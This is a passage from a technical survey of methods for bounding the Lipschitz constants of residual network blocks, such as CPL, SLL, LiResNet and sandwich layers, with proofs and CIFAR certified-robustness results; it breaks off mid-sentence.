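If we know only that Lip(g) = 2, we can't prove a bound below 3 for the block. The branch of x + 2 ReLU(x) has the same constant, and that block has slope 3 for positive x. A tighter bound has to use the direction in which the branch's output changes, as well as the size of the change.

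### Splitting the activation

Fazlyab and colleagues (2023) get some of this information from the activation function. Their method, described earlier for networks without skip connections, takes a linear part out of each activation. Control engineers call this a loop transformation. For ReLU the split is

ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2.

Substituting this into a block x + W₂ ReLU(W₁x) gives

r(x) = (I + ½W₂W₁)x + ½W₂ abs(W₁x),

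where abs takes the absolute value of each entry. Since abs is 1-Lipschitz,

Lip(r) ≤ ‖I + ½W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

In the example, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −2. The first term is |1 − 1| = 0 and the second is 1, so the bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. The linear half of the branch is −x, which cancels the skip connection before we take any norms. With the triangle inequality, we take the norm of each path first, which discards the minus sign.

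This bound is tighter because it uses the fact that ReLU never decreases. The bound 1 + ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ assumes only that the activation is 1-Lipschitz, so it must also hold when |u| replaces ReLU(u). The block would then be x − 2|x|, which has slope 3 for negative x. The loop transformation excludes that case because it uses both ends of ReLU's slope range, 0 and 1. Its bound is never worse than the triangle inequality's, because ‖I + ½W₂W₁‖ is at most 1 + ½‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

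Fazlyab and colleagues also proved that taking out u/2 is the optimal split for a bound of this form when there is no skip connection. There is no general formula for the best split in a block that has one.

The loop transformation can still be loose in more than one dimension. Consider a block with two inputs that applies −|x| to the first and leaves the second alone:

r(x₁, x₂) = (−|x₁|, x₂).

The block's true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the triangle inequality gives a bound of 3. After the split, the linear part acts only on x₂ and the absolute value only on x₁. Each part has norm 1, so the bound is 2, although no input direction attains both norms. No other split gives a smaller bound for this block.

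An LMI can combine the two parts without adding their norms. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) gives such a condition for residual blocks, based on the same kind of quadratic constraints as LipSDP. It also notes that similar conditions cover longer branches and convolutions. For the two-input block, such an LMI gives a bound of exactly 1, and a general proof covers a family of such blocks. But finding the best bound for arbitrary weights again requires solving a semidefinite program, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

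For a chain of blocks, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the linear parts of neighbouring blocks before taking norms. This accounts for some of the misalignment between blocks as well as the cancellation within each one. For a chain of 12 copies of −|x|, the resulting bound is 1. The number of norms grows with the square of the depth, but a GPU can compute many of them in parallel, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the depth.

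On a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the method lowered the average bound on the difference between two scores from 266 to 64. The network was trained using the new bound, which probably favours the method. It also had no skip connections, so the improvement on residual networks could be larger or smaller.

### Averaging the two paths

A simpler remedy is to replace the sum by a weighted average. Su, Byeon and Huang (2021), in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, use blocks of the form

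r(x) = αx + (1 − α)g(x),

where training chooses α between 0 and 1. If g is 1-Lipschitz, the output change is at most α‖Δ‖ + (1 − α)‖Δ‖ = ‖Δ‖, so the block is 1-Lipschitz too.

Averaging a block's input with its branch's output can weaken the signal. With α = ½, if the branch turns an input change into a perpendicular change of the same length, the block's output change is only 0.71 times as long as the input change. After twelve such blocks, the change is 1/64 of its original length.

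Averaging also shrinks the margins, which cancels the benefit of the smaller bound. Suppose the branches consist of linear layers with ReLU or MaxMin. Halving the input and the biases of such a branch halves its output. A network of 12 averaged blocks can therefore reproduce a network of 12 ordinary blocks with every score divided by 4,096. Its Lipschitz bound is 1 instead of 4,096, but its margins are also 4,096 times smaller, so the certified radii are the same. The same argument works for any positive α, because αx + (1 − α)g(x) is α times an ordinary residual block with a rescaled branch.

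It keeps the network 1-Lipschitz throughout training, and Su and colleagues found that it trains well. They compared three 22-layer networks with orthogonal convolutions on CIFAR-10, using a gradient-based attack of size 36/255.

| Connection | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 59.2% |
| Concatenation | 75.2% | 66.0% |
| Weighted average | 87.8% | 76.5% |

The concatenating block splits the channels into two groups, applies a separate 1-Lipschitz function to each and then shuffles the channels. If both functions preserve length, the block does too, which avoids the weakening. It still performed much worse than averaging. Orthogonal layers already keep gradients from fading, so skip connections evidently help these networks in some other way as well.

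The signal may have survived averaging partly because of the starting weights. Su and colleagues found that networks deeper than ten layers trained best when the convolutions started as the identity. When a branch is close to the identity, its output points in nearly the same direction as the skip connection's, so averaging the two shortens the signal only slightly.

The experiment measured accuracy under attack, not CRA, and the networks normalized their input images, which raises the Lipschitz bound. So it shows that skip connections helped these networks resist an attack, but not that they would have improved the certificates. Hu and colleagues cite earlier papers in which residual networks had lower CRA on CIFAR-10 than plain convolutional ones. Both findings make sense if a skip connection improves the network but makes its bound looser.

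### Keeping the branch below 1

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, keep the ordinary sum but require Lip(g) = L < 1. They wanted to use the same architecture to classify images and to generate them, and for this they needed to recover each block's input from its output. Given y = x + g(x), they start with a guess for x and repeat

x ← y − g(x).

Each round multiplies the error by at most L, so the guesses converge to the one correct input.

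The triangle inequality also works in the other direction here. The output change is at least ‖Δ‖ − ‖Γ‖, which gives

(1 − L) ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖Δ‖.

The lower limit means the block's inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L). It also limits how fast gradients can shrink, which a 1-Lipschitz constraint does not do.

The upper limit, 1 + L, is still above 1 for any branch that isn't constant. Behrmann and colleagues build each branch from three convolutions and scale each one to a norm of at most some c < 1, so that L ≤ c³. With c = 0.9, the block bound is 1.73, and 12 blocks have a bound of about 710. That is lower than the 4,096 for 12 blocks with L = 1, but useless for most certificates. If each of K blocks has L ≤ 1/K, the bound for the whole network stays below e ≈ 2.72 at any depth, but each block can then change its input only slightly.

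Requiring L < 1 also excludes blocks that are harmless for robustness. For example, the block −|x| is 1-Lipschitz, but its branch has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The block has no inverse because it sends 1 and −1 to the same output.

The constraint worked well for its original purpose. Behrmann and colleagues report that their image classifiers performed about as well as ordinary residual networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated the norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them, so after training they used the exact method of Sedghi and colleagues to check that every branch's Lipschitz constant was below 1. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) uses the inverse of a network with the same design to reconstruct images from indirect measurements. The inverse's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the factors 1/(1 − Lᵢ). This bound keeps small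 measurement errors from causing large errors in the image.

### Making the block linear

LiResNet, the architecture that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the sum of norms by making the branch a single convolution with no activation inside:

r(x) = x + Wx = (I + W)x.

If the residual branch is a linear map W, the whole block is linear and its Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖I + W‖. For W = diag(−1, 0.5), the triangle inequality gives a bound of 1 + ‖W‖ = 2, but I + W = diag(0, 1.5) has norm 1.5.

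Computing the norm of I + W takes no more work than computing the norm of an ordinary convolution. The identity is itself a convolution, whose kernel has a 1 at the centre for each channel's connection to itself and zeros everywhere else. Adding these ones to the kernel of W gives the kernel of I + W, and power iteration on the resulting convolution estimates the norm. As with any other layer, a strict certificate requires the iteration to have converged.

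A network made only of linear blocks would be linear, so Hu and colleagues put a MaxMin activation, which preserves length, after each block. The bound for the network is the product of the blocks' norms ‖I + W‖ and the norms of the other layers. Each ‖I + W‖ is exact for its block, but the product can still be loose for the network, like any layer product bound. The training loss penalizes a large product rather than forcing each block to be 1-Lipschitz.

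In practice, the block has two further multipliers:

r(x) = x + (1/√K) β Wx,

where K is the number of blocks and β is a learned factor for each channel. Both multipliers are linear, so the block is still a single convolution. The factor 1/√K limits how fast signals grow. If each branch returned a perpendicular vector of the same length as its input before scaling, 12 blocks would lengthen the signal by a factor of 1.6 with this factor and 64 without it.

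To test whether the linear branch helps deeper networks, Hu and colleagues trained three architectures with the same loss and 256 channels. The plain network used one convolution per block and no skip connection. The conventional residual network used two convolutions in each branch with MaxMin between them, and Hu and colleagues bounded each block's Lipschitz constant by 1 + Lip(g). The table gives CRA at a radius of 36/255.

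| Dataset | Blocks | Plain network | Conventional residual network | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

The conventional residual network trained at every depth but gained nothing from the extra blocks, even though it had about twice as many convolutions in its blocks as the other two networks. This fits with its bound being too loose. If the loss penalizes 1 + Lip(g) for each block, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to shrink the branches, and a block with a tiny branch does almost nothing. At six blocks, where the plain network still trained well, the conventional residual network was 3.7 percentage points behind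 it on CIFAR-10.

The evidence is indirect, however, because the conventional and linear blocks differ in where their activations sit as well as in how tight their bounds are. A more direct test would train the same conventional network with a tighter bound, such as the one from the loop transformation, and see whether CRA then rises with depth.

LiResNet's gains from depth were small and soon levelled off. On CIFAR-10, CRA reached 66.9% at 30 blocks and stayed there at 36. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, CRA peaked at 30.7% with 24 blocks and fell to 30.4% with 36. Widening a 12-block network from 64 to 512 channels raised CRA on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 66.9%, a larger gain than from increasing depth from 6 to 36 blocks at a fixed width. These results are from 2023, and later networks have reached higher CRA.

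### Is a linear block just a convolution?

The obvious objection to LiResNet is that it makes residual blocks easy to bound only by turning them into ordinary convolutions. The kernels of I and W can be added into one, which leaves a single convolution with no separate skip connection. A plain network with the same kernel size can therefore represent every function that LiResNet can.

Hu and colleagues agree that the block is a reparameterized convolution, and note that earlier designs such as DiracNet and RepVGG did the same to make training easier. But they argue that how a network is parameterized affects how well it trains. They compare this with convolutions, which are dense layers with many weights shared or set to zero, yet train very differently from dense layers. They also place LiResNet at one end of a scale based on the number of layers per block. A plain network puts all its layers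 in one block, an ordinary residual network puts two or three in each, and LiResNet puts one in each. More blocks limit what a network of a given depth can represent, but they make much deeper networks trainable.

The comparison with convolutions is weak, because a convolution restricts which functions a layer can represent and adding the identity does not. The experiment supports the reply better, because at 18 blocks the plain network failed to train while LiResNet reached its best result in the table. Both networks can represent the same functions, so the difference must come from training.

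The advantage of a LiResNet block over a plain convolution may come mainly from where training starts. The loss has the same gradient with respect to W as with respect to M = I + W, since the two differ by a constant. An optimizer that uses only gradients would therefore change W and M by the same amounts if the two networks started out computing the same function. But with the usual small random weights, a LiResNet block starts close to the identity, which preserves length, while a plain convolution starts as a random matrix that shrinks vectors in many directions. Over 18 layers, this shrinking can leave very little gradient. The multipliers β and 1/√K also change the size of the training steps. Su and colleagues found that deep orthogonal networks train best from the identity, which also suggests that the starting point matters.

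If this explanation is right, a plain network whose convolutions start near the identity should train about as well as LiResNet at 18 blocks. The skip connection in LiResNet would then amount to a good choice of starting weights and step sizes. It would not be the reason the bound is tight, because an ordinary convolution has an equally tight bound.

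## How can a whole residual block be made 1-Lipschitz?

The block x − 2 ReLU(x) is 1-Lipschitz because the branch subtracts 2x from the skip connection when x is positive, which changes the slope from 1 to −1. Meunier and colleagues found a large family of 1-Lipschitz residual blocks that generalizes this example to any number of inputs and neurons. They derived it by treating a residual network as an approximate solution of a differential equation.

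### Distances along a flow

A long chain of residual blocks resembles solving the differential equation dx/dt = F(x) step by step, with time t corresponding to depth. The exact solution moves each starting point along a path called a trajectory, and the map from starting points to end points is called the flow.

Take two trajectories x and z, and let Δ = x − z. The squared distance between them changes at the rate

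d/dt ‖Δ‖² = 2Δᵀ(F(x) − F(z)) = 2ΔᵀJΔ,

where J is the Jacobian of F averaged along the straight line from z to x. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. The number ΔᵀAΔ equals its own transpose, which is −ΔᵀAΔ, so it is zero. Only the symmetric part changes the distance. If the eigenvalues of S always lie between μ and λ, the distance after time t is between e^(μt) and e^(λt) times the starting distance, and the flow is 1-Lipschitz whenever S has no positive eigenvalues.

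The flow of F can be 1-Lipschitz however large the Lipschitz constant of F is. For example, in two dimensions, let F(x) be x rotated by 90° and multiplied by 100. F has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but its flow only rotates the plane, so all distances stay the same.

Descent on a convex function always has the right sign. If F = −∇f, the Jacobian of F is minus the matrix of second derivatives of f. That matrix is symmetric and, for a convex f, has no negative eigenvalues, so two points moving downhill never get further apart. Meunier and colleagues therefore use

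F(x) = −∇f(x) + Ax,

with f convex and A skew-symmetric. The second term is linear because they prove that any smooth F whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere must be linear. All the nonlinearity in this family comes from f. Other choices of F could also satisfy the condition on S, but they leave open how to parameterize them.

The stronger condition of keeping every eigenvalue of S below some negative number is too restrictive, as *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) shows. If F doesn't change over time, all trajectories then converge to a single point, so a classifier built this way would gradually erase the differences between its classes.

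### From a flow to a layer

The simplest way to approximate a flow is the explicit Euler step, x + hF(x), which has the form of a residual block. It keeps moving in the starting direction for the whole step, so it can overshoot. For f(x) = ‖x‖²/2, the exact flow multiplies x by e^(−h), which is below 1 for every positive h. The Euler step multiplies x by 1 − h, so it is 1-Lipschitz only for h between 0 and 2. At h = 3, it doubles every distance.

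The general limit depends on how fast the gradient of f can change. Suppose ∇f is β-Lipschitz, and let G = ∇f(x) − ∇f(z). For a convex f, a result called the Baillon–Haddad theorem gives GᵀΔ ≥ ‖G‖²/β. After a step of size h, the squared distance is therefore

‖Δ − hG‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2hGᵀΔ + h²‖G‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² + h(h − 2/β)‖G‖².

The last term is not positive when 0 ≤ h ≤ 2/β, so any step within this limit is 1-Lipschitz.

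For the skew-symmetric part, no step size works. Since Δ and AΔ are perpendicular,

‖Δ + hAΔ‖² = ‖Δ‖² + h²‖AΔ‖²,

and the step lengthens every Δ that A doesn't send to zero. Ehrhardt and colleagues illustrate this with a frictionless spring, whose energy should stay constant. Each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, it grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps.

Evaluating Ax at the end of the step instead makes vectors shorter. The midpoint rule uses the average of the two ends, and keeps the length exactly:

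x⁺ = x + A(x + x⁺)/2, so x⁺ = (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)x.

This is a Cayley transform. Solving the linear equation exactly gives a matrix exponential, as in SOC. Meunier and colleagues therefore split each step into an Euler step for f and an orthogonal layer for A. They concentrated on f because other researchers had already built orthogonal layers.

They also considered evaluating the gradient at the end of the step, x⁺ = x − ∇f(x⁺). The resulting map is 1-Lipschitz for every convex f, however steep. But finding x⁺ requires solving an optimization problem for every input. They report that training took too long and that the first results were not competitive.

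### The convex potential layer

To turn the Euler step into a layer, take

f(x) = Σᵢ φ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ),

where φ is a convex function of one number and its derivative is the activation σ. For ReLU, φ(u) is u²/2 when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Let W be the matrix with rows wᵢᵀ. The gradient of f is Wᵀσ(Wx + b), and a descent step gives the convex potential layer (CPL):

x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), with τ = 2/‖W‖².

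One can prove that it is 1-Lipschitz without any differential equations. The Jacobian of the block is

J = I − τWᵀDW,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes, all between 0 and 1. For a unit vector v,

vᵀWᵀDWv = Σᵢ dᵢ (Wv)ᵢ²,

which is at least 0 and at most ‖Wv‖² ≤ ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of WᵀDW therefore lie between 0 and ‖W‖², and those of J between 1 − τ‖W‖² and 1. When τ ≤ 2/‖W‖², this range lies within [−1, 1]. Since J is symmetric, its spectral norm is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which is at most 1.

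The branch alone can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the triangle inequality would give a bound of 3 for every such block. With W = 1, b = 0 and ReLU, the layer is the block −|x|. With a single row w and no bias, the layer is the Householder activation described earlier.

CPL treats directions with small singular values differently than spectral normalization does. If W is scaled to have norm 1 and all the neurons are on, the block multiplies a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2s². When s is near 0, this factor is almost 1, so the skip connection carries the direction through the block nearly unchanged. When s = 1, the block reverses the direction but preserves its length. When s is about 0.707, the factor is zero and the block removes the direction.

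### What the proof needs

The minus sign is essential for the 1-Lipschitz bound. With a plus sign, the block x + τWᵀσ(Wx + b) takes a gradient ascent step on the convex function, and its Jacobian I + τWᵀDW can have eigenvalues up to 1 + τ‖W‖² = 3, as in the earlier example x + 2 ReLU(x).

The two matrices must also be transposes of each other. With two inputs, let W = (1, 0), but send the neuron's output to the second coordinate instead of back to the first:

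r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁)).

The branch is still subtracted, but its output now changes at right angles to the input change it responds to, so it cannot cancel that change. For positive x₁, the Jacobian has norm 2.41.

The activation has to be non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all qualify. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does not, because its slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. With the same step size, the eigenvalues of J could reach ±1.26. Shortening the step would lower the bound, but it would still exceed 1. A CPL network also can't use MaxMin, the activation that works best with orthogonal layers. When MaxMin swaps two values, its Jacobian has an eigenvalue of −1, so with W = I the block could stretch a direction by a factor of 3.

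Finally, the proof requires ‖W‖ or an upper bound on it. Meunier and colleagues estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration, running one round per training step and 100 rounds before certification. If the estimate is 1% too low, τ is too large and the bound on the block's Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to about 1.04. Using an upper bound, such as the one from Gram iteration, would avoid this.

A 1-Lipschitz network can include blocks that expand distances if other blocks contract them enough to compensate. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, alternate contracting flows with flows that may expand distances, and limit how long each one runs. They use orthogonal weights and an activation with slope 1 for positive inputs and ½ for negative ones. In continuous time, the contracting flow then multiplies distances by at most e^(−t/2), and the other flow multiplies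 them by at most e^t. The pair is 1-Lipschitz if the contracting flow runs at least twice as long as the other.

Celledoni and colleagues tested the idea with ten-layer networks that classified points in a plane. Over 100 runs, alternating the flows gave a median accuracy of 98%, compared with 97.3% for contracting flows alone. The alternating networks also separated the classes with far less movement, as the total running time of the flows, the study's measure of complexity, fell from 19.8 to 1.8. The accuracies are too close, and the task too simple, for us to conclude much about images.

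### Which functions can CPL represent?

Meunier and colleagues do not know whether CPL networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. They claim that a chain of descent steps cannot produce even every linear 1-Lipschitz function, because some matrices with norm at most 1 are not products of symmetric matrices with norm at most 1.

That claim is wrong. By the singular value decomposition, every square matrix is an orthogonal matrix times a diagonal matrix times another orthogonal matrix. Every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections, which are symmetric. If the original matrix has norm at most 1, so does the diagonal one, and every factor is then symmetric with norm at most 1. Each factor has the form I − 2S, where the eigenvalues of S lie between 0 and 1, so it is a permitted descent step on a convex quadratic function. Several linear steps can therefore produce any square matrix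 of norm at most 1, even though each step is symmetric. The question remains open for nonlinear functions.

### The first CPL experiments

Meunier and colleagues trained four CPL networks in 2021. The smallest, CPL-S, had 20 convolutional blocks with 45 channels, followed by 7 dense blocks of width 2,048. CPL-M had 30 convolutional blocks with 60 channels and 10 dense blocks of the same width. CPL-L had 90 convolutional blocks with 60 channels, and CPL-XL had 120 with 70 channels. Both had 15 dense blocks of width 4,096.

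A CPL block returns a vector of the same size as its input. To add channels, the networks pad the image with channels of zeros, and to reduce the size, they drop some of the outputs. Neither operation can increase the distance between two inputs.

The CIFAR-10 results are averages over three runs. Cayley and SOC are networks with orthogonal layers that Meunier and colleagues retrained for comparison. The number after SOC is the number of layers.

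| Network | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 75.6% | 62.3% | 46.9% | 32.2% | 22 |
| CPL-M | 76.8% | 63.3% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 40 |
| CPL-L | 77.7% | 63.9% | 48.1% | 32.9% | 93 |
| CPL-XL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | 163 |
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% | 31 |
| SOC-10 | 77.6% | 62.0% | 45.0% | 29.5% | 33 |
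| SOC-20 | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% | 52 |

CPL-S beat the Cayley network on every measure and trained faster. CPL-XL took more than seven times as long per epoch as CPL-S and increased CRA by 2.1 percentage points at the smallest radius, but by only 0.8 at the largest. An improved 20-layer version of SOC, with Householder activations and a training term that rewards larger certificates, had a CRA of 36.0% at 108/255, three points above CPL-XL. Its code was not yet public, so Meunier and colleagues copied the figures from the original paper.

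On CIFAR-100 the order changed.

| Network | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 44.0% | 29.9% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 22 |
| CPL-M | 45.6% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 11.3% | 41 |
| CPL-L | 46.7% | 31.8% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 94 |
| CPL-XL | 47.8% | 33.4% | 20.9% | 12.6% | 164 |
| Cayley | 43.3% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% | 31 |
| SOC-10 | 48.2% | 34.3% | 22.7% | 14.0% | 34 |
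| SOC-20 | 48.3% | 34.4% | 22.7% | 14.2% | 53 |

Here even the 10-layer SOC network beat CPL-XL on every measure and took about a fifth of the time per epoch. The networks differed in architecture, optimizer and loss function, so neither table isolates the effect of the layer.

Under a ten-step gradient-based attack, which is fairly weak, CPL did much better than expected from its certificates. At a radius of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, CPL-S beat SOC-10 by more than ten points of accuracy. Meunier and colleagues suggest that the outputs of CPL networks change less than the Lipschitz bound of 1 allows, because the blocks shrink some directions. That would make the networks harder to attack than their certificates indicate.

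Another experiment used a fixed step size instead of 2/‖W‖², which removes the guarantee. With a step of 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 85.1%, and accuracy under attack at 36/255 was 61.5%. With a step of 0.01, the figures were 78.5% and 61.0%. The limit on the step size therefore seems to lower ordinary accuracy by several points.

They also trained networks with 100, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 convolutional blocks, each with 30 channels, without batch normalization or gradient clipping. All of them trained, although accuracy in the deepest ones took a few epochs to start rising. The extra depth did not improve accuracy, but the experiment shows that the skip connections keep gradients usable over 1,000 blocks.

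### A step size for each neuron

CPL uses one step size for the whole block, set by the direction that W stretches most. Suppose W = diag(1, 0.1). Then ‖W‖ = 1 and τ = 2. When both neurons are on, the block multiplies the first coordinate by −1 and the second by 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98, so the second neuron has almost no effect.

SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer), which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each neuron its own step size:

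x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

where T is a positive diagonal matrix with WWᵀ ⪯ T, meaning that T − WWᵀ is positive semidefinite. (Araujo and colleagues call the transposed matrix W, so their condition reads WᵀW ⪯ T.) In the example, T = diag(1, 0.01) is allowed, and the block multiplies both coordinates by −1.

The proof follows the one for CPL. The Jacobian is I − 2WᵀT⁻¹DW. Both T and D are diagonal, so T⁻¹D is diagonal, with entries between 0 and those of T⁻¹. The matrix WᵀT⁻¹DW is therefore symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and its largest eigenvalue is at most that of WᵀT⁻¹W. The nonzero eigenvalues of WᵀT⁻¹W are the same as those of T^(−1/2)WWᵀT^(−1/2), which are at most 1 by the condition on T. So the eigenvalues of the Jacobian again lie between −1 and 1. Choosing T = ‖W‖²I satisfies the condition and gives CPL.

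During training, SLL computes T from a formula:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(WWᵀ)ᵢⱼ| qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the qᵢ are positive numbers that the network learns. With all qᵢ equal to 1, this is the rescaling that AOL uses, applied to Wᵀ, and the same proof shows that WWᵀ ⪯ T. For other values, the proof uses 2|vᵢvⱼ| ≤ (qⱼ/qᵢ)vᵢ² + (qᵢ/qⱼ)vⱼ² in place of 2|vᵢvⱼ| ≤ vᵢ² + vⱼ².

The formula gives a proved bound at every update without power iteration, but it can lead to shorter steps than CPL's. For example, if W has three unit rows in a plane, at 120° to one another, then ‖W‖² is 1.5, but with equal qᵢ every diagonal entry of T is 2, so SLL's steps are a quarter shorter than CPL's. The condition WWᵀ ⪯ T includes CPL as a special case, but this formula for T does not.

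### Sandwich layers

The sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, comes from the same quadratic constraints as LipSDP but has no skip connection:

√2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, and the matrices A and B together limit how much the layer can stretch its input. The constraint requires [A, B] to have orthonormal rows, and a Cayley transform produces such a matrix.

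Since Ψ and D are diagonal, Ψ cancels in the Jacobian, leaving 2AᵀDB. Multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2, because A and B can both have norm 1. To prove a bound of 1, take unit vectors u and v, and let p = Au and q = Bv. Then

uᵀ(2AᵀDB)v = Σᵢ 2dᵢpᵢqᵢ ≤ ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ + qᵢ)² = ½ ‖Au + Bv‖² ≤ ½ (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) = 1.

The first inequality holds term by term. If pᵢqᵢ is negative, the left-hand term is not positive. Otherwise it is at most 2pᵢqᵢ, which cannot exceed (pᵢ + qᵢ)²/2. The last inequality holds because the rows of [A, B] are perpendicular unit vectors, so the matrix cannot lengthen a vector. As with CPL, the proof fails for activations with negative slopes.

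The bound in CPL comes from a branch that opposes its input. A sandwich layer gets its bound by limiting the combined size of the matrices before and after its activation. If both are orthogonal matrices divided by √2 and Ψ = I, the layer becomes two orthogonal layers with an activation between them. Its input and output can have different sizes, so a network of sandwich layers doesn't need padding or truncation. However, no part of the input passes through unchanged.

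### Several layers in the branch

The branch of an ordinary residual block usually has two or three convolutions with separate weights, whereas CPL and SLL use one matrix and its transpose. An LMI of the LipSDP type shows why that restriction is hard to avoid. Consider a block x + Bσ(Cx + b) with two unrelated matrices. The LMI proves that it is 1-Lipschitz if some diagonal matrix Λ with no negative entries makes this matrix positive semidefinite:

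[ 0, −B − CᵀΛ ; −Bᵀ − ΛC, 2Λ − BᵀB ].

The zero appears because the skip connection alone already has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the maximum allowed. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero block on its diagonal must have zeros in the rest of those rows. Therefore B = −CᵀΛ, so the LMI itself requires both the minus sign and the shared weights. The remaining condition is 2Λ − ΛCCᵀΛ ⪰ 0, which is the SLL condition with T = 2Λ⁻¹.

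Now put two layers in the branch, x + Bσ(C₂σ(C₁x + b₁) + b₂). The matrix becomes

[ 0, −C₁ᵀΛ₁, −B ; −Λ₁C₁, 2Λ₁, −C₂ᵀΛ₂ ; −Bᵀ, −Λ₂C₂, 2Λ₂ − BᵀB ].

The zero block now forces B itself to be zero, which disables the branch. So with the skip connection intact, this kind of LMI cannot prove a bound of 1 for a working two-layer branch.

Some residual blocks are 1-Lipschitz even though the LMI cannot certify it. Applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once, so x − 2 ReLU(ReLU(x)) is again −|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best bound the LMI can give for this block is √2, with weights of 2 and 4 for the two neurons. The bound is loose because the quadratic constraints describe each activation separately and lose some information about how the two combine.

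The LMI can give a bound of 1 only if the skip connection is weaker. Replacing x by Ax, with ‖A‖ below 1, turns the zero block into I − AᵀA and leaves some of the allowance for the branch. The task is then to choose A, B and all the matrices Cⱼ so that the LMI holds at every training update without running a solver. For a plain network, the LMI's matrix has nonzero blocks only on and next to its diagonal. In a residual block, the skip connection adds blocks in two corners, linking the first layer to the last, so the usual formulas no longer apply.

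### Gershgorin discs

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, avoid calculating the eigenvalues by using Gershgorin's theorem. It states that each eigenvalue of a matrix lies in a disc centred on one of the diagonal entries, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If every disc lies on the correct side of zero, so do all the eigenvalues. AOL and SLL compare diagonal and off-diagonal entries in a similar way, but within a single layer.

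They assume that A and B are diagonal, so the last inner layer must have the same width as the input. For ReLU, the absolute values in each row of every Cⱼ must add up to less than 2. The weights λ in the LMI then follow from the last layer to the first. A neuron's λ must be at least

(Σ |outgoing weight| × λ of the neuron it leads to) / (2 − the neuron's row sum).

These lower limits can grow quickly. If every row and column sum is 1.8, λ grows by a factor of 1.8/0.2 = 9 per layer, or 729 over three layers. The first matrix, C₁, pays for this growth. Each of its entries can be at most

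(1 − a² − |ab|) / (d₁λ),

where a and b are the matching entries of A and B, and d₁ is the width of the first inner layer. When λ is large, almost nothing gets into the branch.

Juston and colleagues tested the network on ½ sin x between −2π and 2π, a function with a Lipschitz constant of ½. The network produced a straight line with every optimizer, activation, size and learning rate they tried. They traced the failure to very large values of λ in the first layer, which shrank C₁ until only the linear part Ax was left. The bound was valid, but they concluded that the network was unsuitable for approximating functions.

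### Factorizing the LMI

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, December 2025) replaces the discs with an exact test. It factors the LMI matrix as LDLᵀ, where L here is a lower triangular matrix with identity blocks on its diagonal and D is block diagonal. This works like completing the square, one layer at a time. If every block of D is positive definite, the whole matrix is too.

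They set all the weights λ to 1. For ReLU this loses nothing, because rescaling the neurons has the same effect as changing λ, but for other activations it is a restriction. The blocks for the skip connection and the inner layers are then

D₁ = I − AᵀA and Dⱼ₊₁ = 2I − CⱼDⱼ⁻¹Cⱼᵀ.

Each block depends only on the one before it, so the network can construct its matrices in order. To keep the blocks positive, A must have norm below 1 and CⱼDⱼ^(−1/2) must have norm below √2. A formula enforces such limits for any unconstrained matrix W and any α > 0:

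W(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2).

It turns each singular value s into s/√(α + s²), which is always below 1. Taking matrix square roots is slow, so Juston and colleagues use Cholesky factors, which represent the same set of networks with about an eighth of the computation.

The formula for the last block, which limits B, contains an error. Both the skip connection and the inner layers contribute to this block, and squaring the sum of their contributions produces a cross term that the published formula leaves out. As a result, the published constraints do not guarantee the Lipschitz bound. For example, the block

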